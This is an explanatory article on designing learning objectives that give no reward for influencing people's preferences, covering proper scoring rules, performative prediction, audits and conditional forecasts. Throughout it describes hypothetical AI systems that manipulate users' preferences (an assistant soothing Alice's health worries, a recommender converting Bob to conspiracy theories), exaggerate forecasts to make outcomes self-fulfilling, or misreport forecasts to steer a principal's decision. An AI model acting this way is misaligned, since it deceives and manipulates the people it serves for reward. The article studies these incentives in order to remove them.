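# Designing learning objectives that give no reward for influencing the target being learned

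## Why would an AI gain by changing the preferences it is rewarded for learning?

In preference learning, a machine learning system works out what people want from evidence such as ratings, clicks or choices between two options. Developers use it when they cannot write the goal down themselves. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that this model rates highly. Recommender systems, which pick the posts or videos a user sees, learn from clicks in much the same way.

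An AI that learns people's preferences may also talk to them or decide what they see, and either can change what they want. If the developer rewards the system for predicting or satisfying preferences, some of those changes will raise the reward. The design problem is to choose an objective (the rule that turns what happens into reward) under which changing people's preferences doesn't increase the system's reward.

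Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have worked on parts of this problem, often under different names, so a few terms need defining. The *learner* is the AI system or human expert that is scored or rewarded for learning or predicting something. The *principal* is the person or body that asks for the prediction, sets the reward and acts on the answer. The *target* is the thing to learn or predict, such as tomorrow's weather or a user's taste in films.

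Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, draw on an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to describe recommenders that do well by manipulating users into having more predictable preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also cite Russell, but describe systems that influence users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. These worries are similar but distinct, and the difference is easiest to see in the theory of forecasting.

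### Paying for an honest forecast

In 1956 John McCarthy wrote a paper about paying a weatherman for advice. He later recalled in a letter (McCarthy, 1981) that the first problem was to motivate the weatherman to state his actual subjective probabilities. Meteorologists had already encountered this problem. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a payment formula that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950, and McCarthy was the first to state clearly the property that such a formula needs.

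The formula is a *scoring rule*, S(p, i). It gives the payment to a forecaster who reported the probabilities p when outcome i occurred. A forecaster who believes that the true probabilities are q expects, from reporting p, the average of S(p, i) over the outcomes, weighted by q. Write S(p, q) for that average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Under a proper rule no lie beats the truth, and under a strictly proper rule every lie loses. (Much of the recent literature flips the sign and has the forecaster minimise a penalty. The mathematics is the same.)

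Many reward rules that seem sensible fail this test. For example, an assistant might have to predict whether a user will prefer plan A or plan B, and believe that the user will prefer A with probability 0.6. The principal sets the reward equal to the probability the assistant gave to the outcome that occurred. If the assistant reports a probability of p for plan A, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This increases with p, so the assistant does best by reporting a probability of 1, even though it believes the probability is 0.6.

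Two rules that do work recur throughout the literature:

- The logarithmic rule pays log pᵢ, the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred.
- The quadratic rule, or Brier score, pays 2pᵢ − Σpⱼ² − 1, where the sum runs over all the outcomes.

With the logarithmic rule, the assistant expects a score of 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p). The slope of this expression, 0.6/p − 0.4/(1 − p), is zero exactly at p = 0.6, the honest report. The logarithmic rule also matters in practice. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the rule with its sign reversed is the loss developers minimise when they train large language models.

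### Why an honest forecaster earns more on an easy target

All proper scoring rules have the same underlying shape. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, setting aside some technical exceptions, a rule is proper if and only if it comes from a convex function G, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, and strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex. For two outcomes, with p the reported probability of A and G′ the slope of G, the recipe is

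S(p, A) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, B) = G(p) − pG′(p).

The average of these two payments, weighted by the true probability q, is G(p) + (q − p)G′(p). This is the height at q of the tangent to G at p. A convex curve never dips below any of its tangents, so the forecaster does best by reporting q, which gives an expected payment of G(q). The converse holds because, for any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in q, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex.

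So G(q) is what an honest forecaster expects to earn when the true probability is q. For the logarithmic rule, G(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q). For the quadratic rule, G(q) = −2q(1 − q). Both curves are lowest at q = 0.5, where both outcomes are equally likely, and rise to zero as the outcome becomes certain.

Now suppose the assistant can choose how to present the plans. If it presents them neutrally, the user will prefer plan A with probability 0.6. If it pushes plan A, the probability is 0.95. The assistant reports honestly in both cases. Its expected log score (with natural logarithms) is about −0.673 after the neutral presentation (0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) and about −0.199 after the push (0.95 log 0.95 + 0.05 log 0.05). Under the quadratic rule, the scores are −0.48 and −0.095. The assistant scores higher after the push because the user's preference is easier to predict, not because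 the assistant has become more honest or skilful. The difference of about 0.47 in the log score is the *predictability gain*.

Meteorologists have long known that scores mix skill with the ease of the task. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a forecaster may score better in one place or season than in another only because the weather there is more predictable. The usual correction is a skill score. It takes the forecaster's average score, subtracts that of a reference forecast (typically based on the local historical record), and divides by the gap between a perfect forecast and the reference. This correction has a price, since skill scores of that form are generally improper even when the rule underneath is proper. It also takes for granted that the forecaster has no hand in the weather. McCarthy's 1956 paper, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules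 for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note, listed among its assumptions that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the predicted event. That is safe for a weatherman in Seattle but false for an assistant that explains the options to the person whose choice it predicts. (If the forecast itself changes the outcome, which is *performative prediction*, honesty can fail as well.)

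A different strictly proper scoring rule can remove the gain from one particular push, but not from every possible push. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) states that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the true distribution is more extreme, but this holds only for rules that treat the outcomes alike. A principal can add to any proper rule a term that depends only on the outcome, and the rule stays proper. Suppose the principal deducts 1.356 from the log score whenever the user turns out to prefer A. The honest assistant now expects about −1.487 with or without the push. But if it can also talk the user out of plan A, so that the probability falls to 0.05, it expects about −0.266. That is a gain of about 1.22 over the neutral presentation, compared with 0.47 under the plain log score. The deduction tilts the expected-score curve but leaves it strictly convex. A strictly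 convex curve takes any given value at most twice, so no strictly proper rule can give an honest forecaster the same expected score at three different probabilities. A constant score would do so, and it is proper in the weak sense, but it gives the assistant no reason to be accurate.

### Easier to satisfy

A learner that acts on preferences as well as predicting them can gain from changing them in another way. Suppose the assistant finds out which plan the user prefers and then delivers it. The principal's reward is 10 for satisfying a preference for plan A and 1 for satisfying a preference for plan B, perhaps because buyers of plan A leave better ratings. With a neutral presentation, the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. After the push, it is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55. The difference of 3.15 is the *satisfaction gain*. It doesn't depend on forecasting, since the assistant knows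 the user's preference before it acts.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health produces more of it than years of encouraging her to eat vegetables. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. In a second example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and he values the first one the system shows him at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made with the preferences he has at the time, then over any horizon longer than two steps it does best to convert him and keep him converted.

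In the plan A example a single push produces both gains, which hides how different they are. It helps to vary the user's probability of preferring A:

| Probability that the user prefers A | Honest expected log score | Expected reward for satisfying the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.199 | 1.45 |
| 0.50 | −0.693 | 5.50 |
| 0.60 | −0.673 | 6.40 |
| 0.95 | −0.199 | 9.55 |

An assistant that earns only the log score earns as much from a user who firmly prefers B as from one who just as firmly prefers A, and less from an undecided user. An assistant that earns only the satisfaction reward has an incentive to make the user like A, and it gains even by making a firm supporter of B undecided. Moving the probability that the user prefers A from 0.05 to 0.50 raises the satisfaction reward from 1.45 to 5.50, while the log score falls from −0.199 to −0.693.

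The two gains need different remedies, so a designer who has removed one can't assume that the other is gone. Giving a reward of 10 for satisfying either taste would remove the satisfaction gain but leave the predictability gain. Replacing the log score with a fixed reward would do the reverse, but it would also remove the incentive to forecast well.

In real systems, rewarding an AI for satisfying preferences often also rewards it for making them predictable. A recommender usually has to choose what to show before it learns what the user wants. Suppose a correct guess earns one click and a wrong guess earns none. If the recommender influences the user so that its best guess is right with probability 0.95 instead of 0.6, expected clicks rise from 0.6 to 0.95, even though both tastes pay the same when guessed correctly. This seems to be the mechanism behind an example in *Incentives for Responsiveness,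 Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), where a content-selecting algorithm may gain from making users more emotional because their clicks may then be easier to predict.

### What it means to give no reward for influence

The variable x stands for what the learner does to the target, which can be a neutral presentation, a push towards A or a push towards B. V(x) is the highest expected reward the learner can get after doing x, given its best report and action. An objective gives no reward for influence if V(x) is the same for every x available to the learner. The log score fails this condition because V is −0.673 for the neutral presentation and −0.199 for the push.

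V compares only the best performance possible for each x, so the condition still allows rewards for skill. For any given x, a careful forecast can earn more than a careless one. The condition also rules out rewards for keeping people as they are. If the principal penalizes the assistant for every change in the user's preferences, the assistant gains by preventing change, even when the user was about to change their mind independently. Farquhar and colleagues want a learner that does not use people's preferences as a means to its reward, and they explicitly distinguish this from a learner that tries not to influence those preferences or tries to keep them constant.

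Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an indifferent learner, which has no incentive to change preferences, may still change them as a side effect of pursuing something else. Whether this is harmful depends on how robust the preferences are to pressure that isn't aimed at them. They compare robust preferences to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives any amount of fumbling. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that political beliefs may be fairly robust in this sense, and describe proving such robustness as an open challenge.

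Removing the reward for influence is also different from making influence impossible. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) diagrams the learner's situation with arrows from causes to effects. An incentive to control the user's opinions can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the learner's decision to those opinions and from there to the reward. A designer can make influence impossible by cutting the path before it reaches the opinions, for instance by keeping the learner away from the user, but an assistant that cannot affect its user is rarely useful. If the designer instead cuts the path between the opinions and the reward, the learner can still interact with the user but no longer has any reward it could get by changing the user's opinions.

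A principal who prohibits certain ways of influencing preferences adds a penalty for those acts but leaves the reward for influence in place. Someone then has to define the prohibited acts and detect them. Defining them is the hard part, because it requires judging which ways of changing a person's mind are acceptable. The AI can still earn reward through any method of persuasion that the rule fails to cover.

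A weaker fix, which can look like removing the incentive, is to keep the learner from noticing it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes systems that choose their outputs using a deliberately inaccurate model of the world, in which those outputs don't affect parts of the user's state. A developer can also train a learner to care only about its immediate reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) classes an unnoticed incentive like this as present but hidden, and warns that another layer of training may reveal it, such as an outer loop that compares whole learners by their results. The condition on V is stricter because it concerns what the objective rewards, not what the learner has found out so far.

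### Systems trained on human feedback

RLHF contains both kinds of reward. The model that predicts people's comparisons is scored on accuracy, and the chatbot is rewarded for producing what that model predicts people will like. In the plain version of the method, the predicting model can gain little by making people more predictable, because it learns from comparisons they have already made and has no way to influence them. That changes if the same system both talks to people and is scored on how well it predicts them, or if a developer keeps retraining on feedback from users whom earlier versions have influenced.

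The satisfaction gain can arise in any chatbot whose reward depends on how people feel after talking to it. Carroll and colleagues argue that many variants of RLHF most closely resemble objectives that reward undesirable influence. Their argument concerns which behaviour would be optimal under the objective, and whether trained systems behave that way is an empirical question. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) connects the problem to personalised assistants, which take the user's currently inferred preferences as their target, and to sycophancy, the tendency of RLHF-trained models to agree with users whether or not they are right. Sycophancy alone is weak evidence that a model is changing preferences, since the model can please users by appealing to tastes they already have.

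*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points to people who come to depend emotionally on AI therapists and AI romantic partners. It argues that such systems' influence on what people want becomes unavoidable as the systems become more capable, personalised and persistent. If so, designers of these products cannot make influence impossible, and can only prohibit certain behaviour and choose what to reward.

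## Do proper scoring rules keep a forecaster honest when the forecast changes the outcome?

The assistant that pushes plan A first changes the user's mind and then forecasts the result honestly. Often, though, the forecast itself influences the outcome. If a newspaper predicts a bank run, its readers may withdraw their money and cause one. Proper scoring rules are designed on the assumption that forecasts don't affect outcomes. When a forecast does, the rules generally stop rewarding honesty, and if outcomes tend to follow the forecast, the forecaster scores higher by stating more confidence than it has.

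The name *performative prediction* comes from "performative utterance", a term in the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues with bringing the idea to predictive models. In their 2020 framework, they take the measure of error as given and look for models that do well on the data those models bring about. Oesterheld and colleagues instead ask which payment would make an honest forecast the most profitable one.

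Oesterheld and colleagues describe the influence with a function f. If the forecaster reports probabilities p, the outcome follows the probabilities f(p). The forecaster knows f, but the principal doesn't. The forecaster picks a report that maximises S(p, f(p)), its expected score given the report's effect on the outcome. Such a report is called *performatively optimal*. A report is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, which means it is accurate after it has had its effect. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a principal can't conclude anything from p without some limit on the gap between p and f(p).

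Their example is a newspaper's AI that reports the probability p of a bank run, after which the true probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This function has three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, at which the true probability of a run equals the announced one. Under the quadratic rule, announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected score of −0.18. The AI gets its highest expected score, −0.108, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true probability 0.946. The rule therefore rewards the AI both for giving a false forecast and for bringing about a run.

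A fixed point exists whenever f is continuous. If people react to a threshold, there may be none. Boeken and colleagues give the example of policy makers who impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a Covid-19 wave exceeds one half. Distancing prevents the wave, and without it the wave comes. Any forecast above one half then makes the probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no number is accurate. (Forecasting separately for each possible response restores an accurate answer, though it creates new incentives if the forecasts guide the choice of response.)

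### Why exaggeration pays

For two outcomes, the expected score is the height at f(p) of the tangent to G at p:

G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p).

At the best report, unless it lies at 0 or 1, the slope of this expression is zero. Differentiating gives G′(p) + G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)(f′(p) − 1), where G″ is the curvature of G. The two plain G′(p) terms cancel, which leaves

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p) = 0.

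With more outcomes the condition has the same form. Write g for the gradient of G, and Dg and Df for the matrices of derivatives of g and f. Then

Dg(p)(f(p) − p) + Df(p)ᵀg(p) = 0.

The first term rewards accuracy. The second term measures what the forecaster gains by shifting the outcome towards probabilities at which honest forecasts score higher. If the report has no influence, Df is zero and the condition reduces to p = f(p), the usual result for proper scoring rules. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so a fixed point can be optimal only if the second term is also zero there. With two outcomes, this requires either f′(p) = 0 or G′(p) = 0. In the first case, small changes in the report have no effect at that point. For the logarithmic and quadratic rules, the second case occurs only at p = 0.5.

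Either would be a coincidence, and Oesterheld and colleagues make this precise. They draw f at random from a family of smooth functions whose values and slopes are spread out enough that no particular combination has positive probability. With probability one, no report strictly between the extremes is both optimal and a fixed point. They also show that no choice of strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For every such rule and every fixed point away from the extremes, some f has that point as its only fixed point and still makes another report more profitable. (At the extremes honesty can survive. Under the logarithmic or quadratic rule, a forecast of certainty that makes itself true earns the highest possible score.)

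A numerical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a user will prefer plan A with probability 0.6 if the assistant forecasts 0.6, and that every further point in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.4 points. Then f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6). For the quadratic rule G′(p) = 4p − 2 and G″(p) = 4, so the condition becomes

p − f(p) = 0.4(p − 0.5).

The left side is 0.6p − 0.36 and the right side is 0.4p − 0.2, so p = 0.8. The assistant reports 0.8, and the user then prefers plan A with probability 0.68.

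If the true probability is q, a forecaster who reports p has an expected score of −2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q). The first term is the loss from inaccuracy, and the second is the loss from uncertainty about the outcome.

| Report | Resulting probability | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.480 | −0.480 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.007 | 0.461 | −0.468 |
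| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.029 | 0.435 | −0.464 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.065 | 0.403 | −0.468 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.115 | 0.365 | −0.480 |

The loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, while the loss from uncertainty falls in proportion to the exaggeration. A small enough exaggeration therefore lowers the total loss, however weak the influence is. If outcomes moved against the forecast instead, with a slope of −0.4, the assistant would move its report towards 0.5, to about 0.58.

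### How wrong can the best report be?

The answer depends on how strongly the world responds. Let L be the largest factor by which f can magnify a change in the report, so that moving the report by some distance moves the true probabilities by at most L times as much. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the distance between the best report and the truth is at most L‖g(p)‖/γ. Here ‖g(p)‖ is the steepness of G at the report and γ is its smallest curvature there. For two outcomes and the quadratic rule this simplifies to

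|p − f(p)| ≤ L|p − 0.5|.

In the example, the bound is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the gap between 0.8 and 0.68. The logarithmic rule keeps the gap smaller, to at most about 0.22L. Under that rule, the same assistant would report about 0.73, and the true probability would be about 0.65.

If L is below 1, f has only one fixed point, and the distance from the best report to that point is at most the previous bound divided by 1 − L. This guarantee becomes uninformative as L approaches 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that no better one is possible. With a fixed point of 0.6 and the quadratic rule, any slope from about 0.44 up to 1 makes it optimal to report 1. At a slope of 0.9, that report makes the true probability 0.96, which is 0.36 higher than it would have been after an honest report. The assistant's error is only 0.04, so a principal who checks only accuracy would miss most of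 the influence.

In simulations with the quadratic rule and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found cases that reach their bounds for every slope up to 0.5. They also generated 1,000 random linear functions f over five outcomes and kept the 948 for which the computation finished within two minutes. On average, the best report was 0.100 from the truth, equivalent to moving about 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another, and 0.152 from the fixed point. Errors were larger when the fixed point was more lopsided (correlation 0.41) and when the influence was stronger (0.31). Because the functions were random and not estimated from any real audience, these averages show that sizeable errors can occur without a contrived f, but not how large the errors would be for an actual poll or market forecast.

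### Choosing a better rule

For a yes/no question the principal can make the error as small as desired. The condition for the best report rearranges to

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The principal can choose G but not f′, so it needs a curve for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. An exponential curve such as G(p) = e^(Kp)/K has G′(p) = e^(Kp) and G″(p) = Ke^(Kp). The ratio is therefore 1/K at every p, and the error is at most L/K. With K = 20, the assistant in the example reports about 0.633 and the true probability is about 0.613.

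However, this rule penalizes misreporting very unevenly. With K = 20, a small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score about nine million times as much at 0.9 as the same misreport does at 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI trained on such a rule may learn to forecast well only where the penalty is large, and that paying a human expert this way is unrealistic. They also prove that under any rule that guarantees a small error, the penalty must vary by a factor exponential in one over that error, even within a middle range such as 1/4 to 3/4.

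The exponential rule also leaves the forecaster with a strong incentive to influence the outcome. Because e^(Kp) increases with p, an honest forecaster earns more when p is higher. In the bank example, it would aim for the fixed point near 0.9 if p is the probability of a run, and for the one near 0.1 if the principal writes the rule in terms of the probability of no run. A principal who knows which outcome is better could write the rule to favor it, but the forecaster would then be earning its reward through influence, which the principal wanted to avoid.

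With three or more outcomes, proper scoring rules cannot guarantee even near-accuracy. For any L above zero, there is some level of error that no proper rule can guarantee the forecast will stay below. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle and G is a surface above it, with contour lines like those on a map. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an f under which shifting the report sideways along a contour moves the true probabilities uphill, to where honest forecasts score higher. The surface tilts almost the same way at the shifted report, so the forecaster loses less from being inaccurate than it gains from moving the probabilities uphill. With two outcomes there is no sideways direction, which is why the exponential curve works there.

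When influence is weak, the proof shows only that the error must be at least about 0.013 times L. The theorem therefore rules out rules with arbitrarily small errors for questions with many answers, but it leaves open whether a rule with acceptably small errors exists.

### Training that ignores the influence

So far the forecaster has chosen its report with the effect on the outcome in mind. A developer can also use the same scoring rule while ignoring that effect. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the data it produces, with those data held fixed. In the notation here, p* is stable if no other report p has a higher S(p, f(p*)). Under a strictly proper rule, the best response to fixed probabilities is to report them, so the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

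Repeated retraining is one way to reach them. The developer deploys a forecast, observes how often the event occurs, then fits a new forecast to those data and deploys it, so p_new = f(p_old). In the example, a forecast that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.68, 0.632, 0.613 and so on towards 0.6. Each round multiplies the error by 0.4. The procedure converges from any starting point if L is below 1.

Gradient training, in which the developer adjusts the model a little after each outcome, works in much the same way. The developer computes how the score for the outcome that occurred would change with the report. On average this gives Dg(p)(f(p) − p), the accuracy term from the earlier condition, without the influence term. Ordinary supervised learning therefore moves the forecast towards 0.6. Reinforcement learning, which treats the score as a reward and makes high-scoring reports more likely, restores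 the influence term and moves the forecast towards 0.8. An outer loop of training can also restore the influence term. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a trained model may pursue an objective other than the training objective when it faces new questions, so a stable procedure doesn't guarantee a forecaster that is indifferent to its influence.

A prediction market can have a similar effect. In a simplified model, the market's forecast weights each trader's forecast in proportion to the trader's capital. A trader with little capital can hardly move the outcome, so it earns most by being accurate. If all the traders are this small, the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point. One large trader can still leave the market's forecast wrong.

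Recent work treats stability as a practical goal and studies how much data is needed to reach it. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops ways to measure uncertainty across a sequence of retrained models, including language models whose updates change the data they later train on. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies predictions that are sets of labels, where each set should contain the right label with a chosen probability. If sensitivity to the prediction, L, is below 1, the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)², so a sensitivity of 0.9 requires about a hundred times as much data as a sensitivity of 0. If L is 1 or above, no method can achieve the chosen probability and still exclude any labels.

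A forecast at a fixed point is accurate, but the outcome may still be bad. In the bank example, retraining from any forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and retraining from any forecast above 0.6 leads to 0.9. (The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable because f magnifies small errors there by a factor of 1.225.) A model first trained on data from a panic could therefore settle at 0.9. Its forecasts would be accurate, but the bank would face a run nine times out of ten, even though a forecast of 0.1 would also have been accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality can't be refuted by the data it induces, and asks whether predictors that shape their data are valuable at all.

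Oesterheld and colleagues still think stable training is probably safer than score maximisation. A maximiser chooses among fixed points, and under a strictly proper rule it prefers extreme ones to any that lie between them. With stable training, the fixed point reached depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure, so the system isn't selecting an outcome for its own reward. That is an advantage, but the outcome is accidental and may not be good. The researchers suggest using such forecasters only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable, which someone has to establish beforehand.

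### Adding audits

A principal might also try to catch dishonest forecasts with an audit. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert who faces both a scoring rule and an audit. Let p₀ be the probability of the event before anyone makes a forecast. In the "drift" model, the true probability moves from p₀ part of the way towards the forecast, as in the example with slope 0.4. In the "reversion" model, an extreme forecast pulls the probability towards 0.5, as when supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win don't bother to vote. The expert's expected penalty from the audit is zero for reporting p₀ and rises smoothly as the report moves away from it.

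No finite audit cost makes a strictly proper rule honest in either model, except when p₀ is 0, 0.5 or 1. The audit cost is at its minimum when the expert reports p₀, so its slope there is zero and a very small lie costs next to nothing. In the drift model the gain from influence does have a slope there, so a small lie pays. With the quadratic rule, p₀ = 0.6 and a drift of 0.4, Chan's formula for the best report becomes

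0.6 + 0.08/(k + 0.4),

where k measures the severity of the audit. Without an audit this is 0.8. It falls to 0.7 at k = 0.4 and to 0.62 at k = 3.6, and never quite reaches 0.6. Heavy audits can therefore make the lie small enough to ignore.

Chan's full repair replaces the scoring rule with a fixed salary, subject to the audit. The expert's income no longer depends on the outcome, so influencing the outcome earns nothing, and reporting p₀ minimises the expected cost of the audit. Honest reporting then depends entirely on the audit, but the formula for the audit's cost contains p₀, which the principal hired the expert to find. Chan admits this and adds that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one. Investigators can subpoena a bank's documents to find out whether it lied about a key figure, but Chan sees no obvious way to impose such a cost on an algorithm.

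The audit also changes the standard of honesty. It rewards an estimate of what would have happened without the forecast, which is closer to a counterfactual oracle (an AI that predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction) than to a fixed point. In the reversion model, a report of p₀ is generally wrong by the time the event takes place, because the report has moved the probability.

### Paying only for accuracy

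Boeken and colleagues first prove a broader impossibility result. They let the forecaster give a separate forecast for each value of an intermediate event, such as each possible government response, and assume that the forecasts affect the outcome only through that event. An accurate set of forecasts then always exists, but no ordinary scoring rule is reliable across all such situations. The result covers any rule under which an honest forecast of a hard-to-predict outcome can score worse than a somewhat wrong forecast of an easier one, including the logarithmic and quadratic rules.

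The proof constructs a situation in which accurate forecasts have a higher expected penalty than inaccurate ones. Suppose that an event has probability 0.5 in case 0 and 0.25 in case 1, and that case 1 arises only if the forecaster gives at most 0.4 for case 0 and at least 0.4 for case 1. The penalty is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not (half the quadratic loss in the table). Accurate forecasts lead to case 0 and an expected penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.4 for both cases, case 1 arises and the expected penalty is 0.21. Both forecasts are then wrong, including the one for the case the principal observes. Choosing the case at random a third of the time narrows the gap, to roughly 0.24 against 0.22, but doesn't close it. The theorem shows only that each such rule fails in some situation, so a principal who knows how the influence works may still find a rule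 that works in that situation.

Their repair uses the two losses in the table. In the halved form, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

where q is the true probability after the forecast. The first part is the *divergence*, which measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The second part depends only on how uncertain the outcome is, and it is the source of the predictability gain. If the principal charges only for the divergence, a report of 0.8 in the example has an expected penalty of 0.0144 and a report of 0.6 has none. A forecaster that knows q can always bring its expected penalty to zero by reporting q, whatever it has done to the outcome. The highest expected reward V(x) is then the same for every form of influence x, which no strictly proper scoring rule can achieve.

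The difficulty is that the principal doesn't know q. Expanding the divergence gives p² − 2pq + q², so the principal needs an unbiased estimate of q², meaning one that is right on average. A single yes/no outcome can't supply it. Whatever amount the principal assigns to "yes" and to "no", the expected value is a straight-line function of q, and q² is a curve. Two independent outcomes under the same forecast are enough, because both are "yes" with probability q². The principal can then charge

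(p − y₁)(p − y₂),

which equals (p − q)² on average. For a report of 0.6, the charge is 0.16 if both outcomes are "yes", 0.36 if both are "no" and −0.24 if they differ. If the true probability is 0.6, these average to zero.

Boeken and colleagues give a formula for the penalty with n outcomes, (p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where p̂ is the observed share of "yes". They also give a version for numerical outcomes. If the forecaster makes separate forecasts for several cases, the principal needs at least two outcomes in each case. In theory, having more than two doesn't change the incentive, since the forecaster cares only about the average penalty. In practice, the penalty is noisy. For the report of 0.8, each pair of outcomes gives a penalty with a mean of 0.0144 and a standard deviation of about 0.23. A learner would need about 260 pairs before the average penalty exceeded its own standard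 error, so a training process could take a long time to detect the penalty for exaggerating.

The data requirement restricts the method to forecasts that the principal can test repeatedly. A website that shows the same forecast to many similar visitors can collect enough outcomes, provided that the visitors don't influence one another. An election provides only one outcome for each set of forecasts. Two banks could provide two outcomes, but a run on one may set off a run on the other. If the second outcome always matches the first, the penalty becomes the ordinary quadratic one, (p − y₁)², and the forecaster again gets the full gain from making the outcome more predictable.

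The divergence payment removes the reward for making outcomes more certain, but a forecaster that doesn't know the true probability q can still gain by steering towards situations it understands better. Suppose it thinks q is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Its best report is 0.6, and its expected charge is 0.04 even if the two outcomes are independent given q. If it could instead steer towards a situation where it knew q was exactly 0.5, its expected charge would be zero.

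## Why does an adviser scored for accuracy steer the decision, and does randomising stop it?

Many forecasts change the outcome only because somebody acts on them, as when the forecast of a Covid-19 wave leads to distancing. In such cases the principal can ask for a separate forecast for each action it might take. The forecaster would then give the wave a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it, and both forecasts stay accurate whatever the government does. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, forecasts this way when it predicts temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution.

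Boeken and colleagues work out when this succeeds. They draw the forecast F, the action A and the outcome Y as a causal diagram. In the simplest good case the diagram is a chain, F → A → Y, so the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. For any given action, the forecast then makes no further difference:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that the forecaster issues F. They call such a target *forecast-invariant*. It has exactly one accurate set of forecasts, so the forecaster no longer has to look for a fixed point.

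A direct arrow from F to Y can break the chain, as when a patient recovers better for having heard that an operation usually works. So can a hidden common cause of the action and the outcome. Suppose a manager hires a developer with a poor forecast only when the manager privately knows that the project is easy. Developers hired after a poor forecast will then do well, while those hired after a good forecast will do less well because the manager hires them for hard projects too. The success rate given the action again depends on the forecast. The general condition is that A *d-separates* F from Y, which means roughly that no route in the diagram carries information from F to Y once A is known. Boeken and colleagues prove that for someone who knows only the diagram, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, there is some mechanism that fits the diagram under which no forecast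 is accurate.

### Only one forecast meets its test

Separate forecasts solve the problem of self-defeating predictions, but the principal takes only one action and sees only that action's result, so it can never check the other forecasts. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, which sends all the drivers to Route B, where it can forecast well, and nobody learns whether Route A would have jammed.

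Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this incentive in 2010. In their model, an expert forecasts each action's chance of success, and the principal takes the action with the highest forecast, a rule they call *max*. The expert cares only about its own score. In their example, the first action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. If the expert reports both probabilities honestly, the principal takes the first action and the expert's expected log score is −0.693. If the expert instead reports 0.2 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, the principal takes the second and the expert's expected score is −0.562. The lie raises the expert's expected score by 0.131 and halves the principal's chance of success.

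Here too, the adviser scores better by making the outcome more predictable. It does this by steering the decision toward the action whose outcome is easier to forecast, without changing what either action would lead to.

Whether a scoring rule has this fault depends on its expected-score curve, G. An expert that forecasts the chosen action honestly expects a score of G(q), where q is that action's chance of success. The expert can get any action chosen by giving the others low enough forecasts, so it will steer the principal to the action with the highest G(q). The principal wants the action with the highest q, and the two are always the same action only if G rises all the way from q = 0 to q = 1.

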